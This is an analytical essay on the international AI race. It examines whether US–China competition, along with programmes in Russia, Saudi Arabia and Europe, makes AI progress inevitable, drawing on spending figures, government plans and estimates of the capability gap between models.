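# The AI race between China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Europe, and whether it makes AI progress inevitable

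## What is the AI race, and what does "inevitable" mean?

The AI race is the competition among governments, and among the companies they fund or encourage, to build and use artificial intelligence ahead of their rivals. The United States and China lead it. Russia, Saudi Arabia and European countries run smaller programmes, for partly different reasons. Many people who follow the race conclude that nobody can stop AI from improving, because a country that held back would only lose its place to another. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on several separate claims about states, companies and technology, any of which could be false. People who call AI progress "inevitable" also don't all predict the same thing.

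### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and compute. This is why discussions of an AI race so often focus on chips and power stations.

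Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might exceed people by as much as people exceed frogs or fieldmice. Neither term has a precise threshold. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers say it already exists.

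On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. In official US usage, "super intelligence" therefore now covers any software the law counts as AI, which could include a mail-sorting program, whether or not it surpasses people.

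Governments connect AI with wealth because they expect it to do, or speed up, work that people do now, including research. More than half of those surveyed in 2023 thought it at least as likely as not that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it makes anyone richer. Some analysts also worry that advanced AI could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by giving its enemy a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The most extreme possibility is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive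 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A government can act on these possibilities without being convinced of them, as long as it can't rule out a rival achieving them first.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for AI up to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan describes AI as both "a new focus of international competition" and "a new engine of economic development". The Council wanted China to keep step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It argued that China had to plan at the national level because the major developed states were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness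 and national security. It also conceded that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People who quote this line usually leave out the rest of the speech. AP's *Putin* (2017) reports that he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, quotes his promise that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares its nuclear technologies. In context the remark was closer to a warning than to a declaration of intent, but it was repeated as a declaration. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credits it with bringing AI to the forefront of international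 politics.

For years in Washington, "AI race" could mean either another economic competition or a contest for control of the world's future. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the second meaning took hold in 2024, mostly because of two essays: *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Late that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

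Republicans and Democrats both used this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites President Joe Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. In July 2025 the White House publicised Trump's boast that America "started the AI race" and would win it.

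Trump made his best-known statement about the AI race in September 2026, in reply to Amodei's call for the industry to build AI more slowly. He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the campaign against AI pleased nobody but China. He then wrote, in a post that *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) reproduced, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan as a sign of how firmly the race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Putin's prize for the winner was ruling the world and the State Council's was a trillion-yuan industry, but Trump named no prize, which makes his slogan easy to agree with.

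Some researchers doubt that the word "race" fits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China race began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real contest for AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise thought that no race to AGI was yet under way, despite the rhetoric. What the two governments fund and build is better evidence than their slogans of whether they want the same thing.

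### The argument in five premises

The step from "there is a race" to "AI progress is inevitable" usually goes by in a sentence. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Several states believe that falling behind in AI would cost them security or wealth.
2. This belief causes them to invest in parallel.
3. None of them will stop unless the others do, and they cannot reliably agree to stop together.
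4. If one of them stops anyway, the others can carry progress on.
5. Investment keeps producing progress.

If all five hold, AI keeps improving whatever any single actor does.

The argument that competition makes AI progress inevitable is older than the present rivalry. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in a 1993 paper for NASA that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because being first would bring such large gains. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe this appeal to competition as new for Vinge, who ten years earlier had relied on trends in technology and made no claim about human society.

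The argument that the race makes AI progress inevitable is different from the argument that countries should race. Mateusz criticizes the case for the United States racing, which rests on claims such as that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage and that American dominance would be good. Someone can reject all of those claims and think the race a calamity, yet still believe that it will continue and that AI will improve as a result. Someone who favors racing also need not think progress is inevitable, and may urge haste because they think it isn't.

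Public statements are strong evidence that governments fear falling behind. They are much weaker evidence that this fear is why data centres get funded, because companies also build them for profit. If profit turned out to be nearly the whole cause, the race argument would lose its second premise, but its conclusion could still be true, because AI might keep improving for commercial reasons.

The premise about stopping combines two claims, that no state will stop alone and that states cannot arrange to stop together. Most of what politicians and executives say supports only the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Racing advocates often go further and say China would race whatever the United States did. Even if they are right, two governments that both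 wanted a halt might still be able to arrange one. Whether they could depends on verification and trust, and needs separate evidence. This question has not always been discussed fairly. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where most participants came from the technology industry. Leach found that arguments for particular forms of regulation came with dismissals of the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

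Whether the others could carry on if one actor stopped depends on that actor's replaceability, the degree to which others would do its work instead. A country whose companies copy the most advanced AI systems is easy to replace, but one whose companies develop those systems, or which makes a part that nobody else can make, may not be.

Only the premise about investment concerns the technology itself. Governments could race for years and make little progress. Mateusz writes that research might plateau, or that another "AI winter" might set in, a period when disappointing results drive funding away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that although each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, a steeper curve succeeds it, so the overall trend stays exponential. There is some truth to this as a description of the past, at least for computer hardware, but it doesn't guarantee that the next curve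 will arrive on time.

The conclusion is also only that AI keeps improving whatever any *single* actor does. Even a sound version of the argument would leave open what several governments could do jointly, just as voters together decide an election although one ballot almost never changes the result. The only premise relevant to joint action is the claim that governments cannot reliably agree.

### What "inevitable" can mean

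Some people who call AI progress "inevitable" mean only that AI will make some further progress, so that next year's best model will do something this year's cannot. Others make the stronger prediction that progress will continue at today's pace. Others mean that developers will eventually reach superintelligence, and some mean that they will reach it by a particular path, such as building ever larger models in a contest between two superpowers.

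Some writers have predicted the outcome of AI progress without predicting the path to it. In 1983 Vinge published the claim that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which machines would transform human life past recognition, was bound to come. Yet Fisher and Severini note that he thought the process leading there "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". Kurzweil predicts both, and expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s. More recent essays by the heads of AI companies make similar predictions in milder terms. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Altman and Amodei both present the arrival of AGI as the natural continuation of human history. Altman describes the way there as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", though people can withhold their will.

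A premise can support one of these predictions without supporting another. One such premise is that other countries would continue developing AI if one stopped. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported in January that Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones, although the United States kept a commanding lead in the quality and quantity of its chips. If every American developer stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers would probably catch up and then make some advances of their own. This is decent support for *some* further progress. It gives no reason to expect superintelligence, because the ability to follow closely behind a leader does not show that anyone can achieve what no leader has. It also does not establish that progress would continue at the same pace, given the gap in chips.

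An outcome is inevitable if no realistic course of events avoids it, so showing that it is likely is not enough. Fisher and Severini distinguish the strong position that AI will inevitably transform humanity from the weak position that it is likely to. Bostrom took the weaker view in 2009 and named two conditions for what he called "posthumanity", that current technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both would probably hold, but that nobody could guarantee either.

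Between the two is a conditional claim, that AI progress is inevitable *unless states agree otherwise*, which is often what people mean when they use the stronger word. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, make a claim of this kind when they say that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if people keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down. People who believe the conditional claim have a reason to work on an agreement, whereas those who think progress is inevitable regardless have a reason to give up on one, and perhaps to race. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to move first, so a prediction can help bring about the behaviour it depends on.

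"AI progress" can also mean two things: better models, or wider use of existing ones. The 2017 plan from China's State Council covered both, calling for world-leading theory and for AI in factories, hospitals, farms, courts and national defence. Wider use could continue for years even if models stopped improving, because most organisations take a long time to absorb a new tool. A better model may change little in an economy until companies have reorganised around it. So a government's large order for chatbots is evidence of wider use, but hardly evidence that the next generation of models will be more capable. The five premises concern better models. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications. If that is right, some of what Washington sees as a race to build the best models is a competition to put AI to use, and a country can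 do well in that with last year's models.

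## What are the United States and China building, and are they after the same thing?

The United States and China are both building data centres, chips and models. Companies put up most of the money in both countries, and American companies are spending roughly five to seven times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. The best American models are still ahead, by about four to eight months according to most careful estimates. The two governments' plans are more alike than their slogans. Neither government has announced a date for building superintelligence, though several companies in both countries say they want to build it.

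### The American programme

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. These include removing rules that slow AI companies, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, and helping to sell American chips and models to allied countries as a package. The stated aim is global dominance in AI. The plan contains no programme to build AGI, and in one passage the administration argues that the main bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of models.

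The congressional commission that called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" wanted something much closer to a state AGI project. It proposed multiyear federal contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI its highest procurement priority, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. The commission can only advise, and the nearest thing Washington has to its proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. It is meant to speed up science by connecting the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories, training models on them, and using AI agents to plan and run experiments. The Energy Department announced only a little over $320 million for such work the following month. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and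 xAI were worth at most $200 million each. Congress approved far more for chip factories in 2022, with roughly $39 billion in manufacturing grants.

Companies spend on another scale altogether. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what four companies expected in January to spend over 2026 with what they expected in October:

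| Company | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times that of two years before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds a fifth company and puts the total at as much as $828 billion. AI accounts for most of the growth, though the budgets also cover other spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion between July and October because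 outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

### The Chinese programme

China's main AI policy is about using AI. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines, the State Council told ministries and local governments to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. The Council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, though that rate seems hard to measure. The Council set no comparable target for AGI.

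In March 2026, China's legislature adopted a five-year plan that runs to 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, published the previous October, called for carrying out AI Plus across the whole economy. They also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a short list of technologies that China still has trouble making for itself. Integrated circuits come first on that list, so this language, which is urgent for a planning document, concerns chips rather than AI models.

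State funding has followed the same priority. The third phase of China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025 the Big Fund helped set up a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan, and two months later China's economic planners announced a venture fund meant to draw in about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other new technologies. These sums can't simply be added together, because the funds overlap and will pay out over a decade or more.

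Even so, Chinese companies appear to spend much more than these funds do. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed firms to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium estimates that the Chinese build-out is 15% to 20% the size of the American one. The 13 firms' expected spending for the year is about two-thirds of what the four American companies spent between July and September. The 13-firm total excludes ByteDance, the unlisted owner of TikTok, so it understates Chinese spending.

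Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance dominate this spending. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent's was 52.8 billion. In 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), the analyst Pei Pei estimates that at least 80% of the combined total went on AI, and guesses that ByteDance, which publishes no accounts, spends at least about as much as Tencent. Other Chinese internet companies, such as Baidu, spend 6 to 8 billion yuan a quarter. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, but at its mid-2026 rate it would spend that much in less than a year and a half.

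Spending in a single quarter can be misleading, though. 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) cites calculations by the investment bank Jefferies that capital spending by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent rose 105% in the second quarter, compared with 88% at the three big American cloud businesses. Over four quarters, it rose only 30%, compared with 76% for the Americans. Tencent's second-quarter jump included large advance payments for computing capacity, and Alibaba partly attributed its own to the timing of purchases and more expensive components. Chinese companies are still raising more money for AI. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026) lists a $10.2 billion share sale by Alibaba, a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance, and a funding round of at least $11.9 billion for DeepSeek, the developer whose cheap models startled American investors in early 2025.

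Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures count what investors put into private companies and leave out most state money and what Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own revenue, so they are a poor guide to how much China is building.

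China is weakest in chips. The American companies buy Nvidia's processors or design their own, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips. Export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy and keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of Chinese factories. Huawei makes the leading domestic alternative, the Ascend series, and has published a schedule of new versions up to 2028. It concedes that a single Ascend chip trails Nvidia's best, and tries to make up for this by linking thousands of them together.

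Chinese buyers are moving towards domestic chips. In May, ByteDance raised its planned 2026 spending by at least 25% and gave domestic chips a larger share, partly to "heed Beijing's call" (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). In December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly shifting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers (TechNode, 2026, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*).

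The shortage shows up in estimates of the computing used to train individual models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. Epoch labels both numbers speculative, but the gap is so large that both could be well off and Grok 4 would still have taken more.

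China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and the AI Index ranks it ahead in energy infrastructure. But the International Energy Agency estimates that American data centres still accounted for about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, compared with 25% for Chinese ones.

### How far apart are the models?

People measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models in percentages or in months. The percentages are almost meaningless, though they make better headlines.

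Take the AI Index's figure of 2.7% for March 2026. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* shows where it comes from. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower rating. But Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where only the difference between two players matters. If *d* is that difference, the stronger model should win a share of votes equal to

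1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a 39-point gap, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage gap would fall to 1.6% without any model getting better or worse.

Other percentages come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a record low of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Treating all these figures as one series would suggest that the gap doubled between March and June, when Bloomberg Intelligence found it was shrinking.

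It is easier to interpret a lag in months, measured from the first American model to reach some level of ability to the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. But even this index can't reliably rank models with close scores. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with an error range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8, with a range of 144.5 to 148.8. Because the ranges overlap, the index doesn't show whether DeepSeek had caught up with a model more than seven months old.

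The US government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had seen, about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI placed it near GPT-5, from August 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and fell short most clearly in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. Its findings call for some caution because it belongs to a government that wants to win the race, but it ran private tests, which developers can't tune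 their models to.

Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the argument started again. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the part of a program that users see. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, declared in a report that China had caught up. Moonshot's own results were more modest. Of the 35 benchmarks the company published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought K3 was at least four months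 behind and probably six. He pointed out that all of its scores came from running it at maximum effort, which typically takes far more computing than the American models use in similar tests.

The widest gap appeared in hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American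 models. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they calculated K3's overall cyber score from a single benchmark.

A good part of the disagreement is about which abilities to count. Chinese models come closest on front-end coding, mathematics and tests where people vote for the answer they prefer, and they do much worse at hacking and abstract reasoning. The estimates also differ in which models they compare. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the British institute's estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of four months for the period since January 2026 is also for open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but comparing open models with closed ones is not quite the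 same as comparing China with the United States. All of these estimates use models that testers could access, so they leave out any lead that a company keeps inside its own laboratory.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones. Those tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and the lag may be about to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The months are also "denser now", as Mowshowitz puts it, so each month of lag represents more progress than it used to.

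A short lag behind American models is weaker evidence of China's independent strength than it looks, because the lag doesn't separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and talent from what they derive from the United States, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this distinction.

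### Does China want superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. On his roadmap, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world to assist people, and finally improves itself. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has long described AGI as his company's purpose. People who believe that China is racing can also point to the Communist Party's Politburo, which called in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which is a much less ambitious goal.

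Rendall and colleagues cautiously disagree. They argue that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are so far missing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups that stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

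That argument is about what China is not doing. The claim that Beijing puts wide adoption first rests mostly on AI Plus and on how Chinese companies behave. The German broadcaster DW says China has taken "a very different path" from the United States, with dozens of open models built on technology that is "good enough". A company that mainly wants its advertisements to work better also has no pressing need for superintelligence. Jefferies' analysts note that Tencent and Alibaba can earn back their spending inside their existing businesses, through better-targeted advertisements and shopping recommendations, whereas the American cloud companies depend more on selling AI to others.

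The roadmaps are weak evidence about the Chinese state, even if Wu meant every word. Wu was speaking to customers on behalf of a company that sells computing power, and American executives make similar promises to similar audiences. A company may also hope to build things its government won't pay for. But corporate ambitions and government spending are less separate in China than in the United States. If the Party made superintelligence a national priority, Alibaba's ambition would quickly become useful to it.

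Chips are better evidence, because Beijing has had to choose between capability now and independence later. It has pressed companies to buy domestic chips, even though they are worse. A leadership that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to get it would dominate the rest, would want every good chip it could get. Beijing's choice looks like preparation for a long competition. It doesn't prove indifference to superintelligence, since a government that expected Washington to cut off supplies at the worst possible moment might do the same. American policy is just as hard to reconcile with a sprint to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own export controls, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions.

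Open models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's parameters within two weeks of the launch, and a state seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to everyone, including Americans. But a follower gives away less than a leader would by publishing its models, and it gains users.

Spending figures don't show whether the two countries are after the same thing, because the same data centre can train a new model or serve an old one to shoppers. Pei notes that DeepSeek first used its new funding to build a large data centre, and concludes that the low-cost route to the frontier has failed. Liang's own account, which Stan (2026) quotes in *China's AI financing gap*, is more modest: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

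A change in how China uses its scarce computing would settle the dispute. If Beijing ordered Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to pool their chips for one laboratory, or paid for training runs that DeepSeek can't afford, it would be very hard to argue that China only wants adoption. For now, China's efforts are scattered. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China. If several Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models at once and their researchers stopped publishing, that would also suggest China wants more than adoption. One company doing so would mean little, as it might just want to charge more. It would also help to know how much computing goes into training new models and how much into running existing ones, but companies rarely publish those figures.

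Based on what is public today, the most likely reading is that several Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the government mainly wants AI adoption and independence from foreign chips and is content to let the companies try.

The argument that AI progress is inevitable starts from the premise that several states believe falling behind would make them poorer or less secure. They can believe this without wanting the same thing. In *AI Race*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first stays the winner. An indefinite race has no finish line and a loser can recover, so each side has to try to stay ahead at every moment, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Prasad and Welch consider AI an indefinite race. They argue that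 a country that used AI better would grow faster, and that economic strength has tended to decide large wars. Even a brief Chinese lead might tempt Xi Jinping, China's leader, to move against Taiwan before the lead disappeared. On this view, Washington has reason to fear China even if China has never considered building superintelligence.

Whether the two countries are after the same thing matters more for what the fear leads them to do. A government that wants AI in every factory can make do with models that are six months old, so its rivalry with the United States will push it to keep up rather than to take the lead. How fast the most advanced models improve would then depend mostly on a handful of American companies. If both governments believed that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, neither could accept second place, and both would push to advance the frontier.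 Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

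## What are Russia, Saudi Arabia and Europe building, and does it matter for AI progress?

Russia, Saudi Arabia and the European Union are all building data centres and models, but none of them has a home-grown company at the frontier. Russia mostly adapts Chinese models because it can't get enough chips to train many of its own. Saudi Arabia has money and energy, and wants to rent data centres to American AI companies and invest in them. The EU has good researchers, a few smaller developers and many paying customers. Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. All of them speed up AI progress somewhat, mainly by helping to pay for it, but they would find it much harder to continue it on their own.

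### Russia

Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, holds an annual conference in Moscow called AI Journey. On 26 November 2026 Putin told the audience that Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). His stated fears were about foreign control, not about another country reaching superintelligence first. The Kremlin also hopes that AI will make up for a shortage of workers, worsened by the war and emigration, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

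Putin proposed a national AI strategy updated to run to 2036, with an accompanying plan of action. He wants Russia to keep developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products. Коммерсантъ's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026) lists other announcements from the same day, including data centres that the state would build with private partners and an order to develop large and small nuclear plants for AI. An earlier version of the strategy aimed for AI to add a total of more than 11 trillion roubles (about $134 billion) to Russia's GDP by 2030, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

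Putin was less enthusiastic about the most advanced models. He said that their cost keeps rising, that their commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects should take this into account. Век's *Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ* (2026) reports that he also called electricity and electronic components a "bottleneck". He said that having the newest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, which РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) presented as a revision of his 2017 remark about ruling the world. Russia can't buy the best chips, so Putin has an obvious reason to say that the best models aren't decisive. But he may also believe it, and his spending plans fit that view.

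Sber presented GigaChat 4, the latest version of its main language model, at the conference, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). A few days earlier, experts had told Ведомости that the largest model Sber was about to present had cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or roughly $50 million to $75 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend more than that every hour. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, has its own assistant, Alice AI. The browser that includes it has 71 million monthly users, according to 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russia's absence from the AI headlines. Russian companies have a real market, which they won partly because sanctions drove Western products out.

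All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Russia's data centres, including those not used for AI, have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while Musk's xAI runs 1.3 gigawatts at one campus outside Memphis. Even companies that have the chips struggle to build more, because utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres to the grid. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex facilities that held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Yandex later said that 3% of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost, and full repairs could take up to six months.

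Much of what Russia calls its own AI is built on Chinese models. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen. A law in force since 1 September 2026 defines two kinds of Russian model. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible, while a "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, the government also checks both kinds for compliance with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

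Developers normally start training a model with random parameters, or weights. Yandex openly says that it started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen instead, and that this cut a full training cycle to about a tenth of the time. This is a sensible choice for a company short of chips, but it makes Yandex dependent on Alibaba continuing to publish its models.

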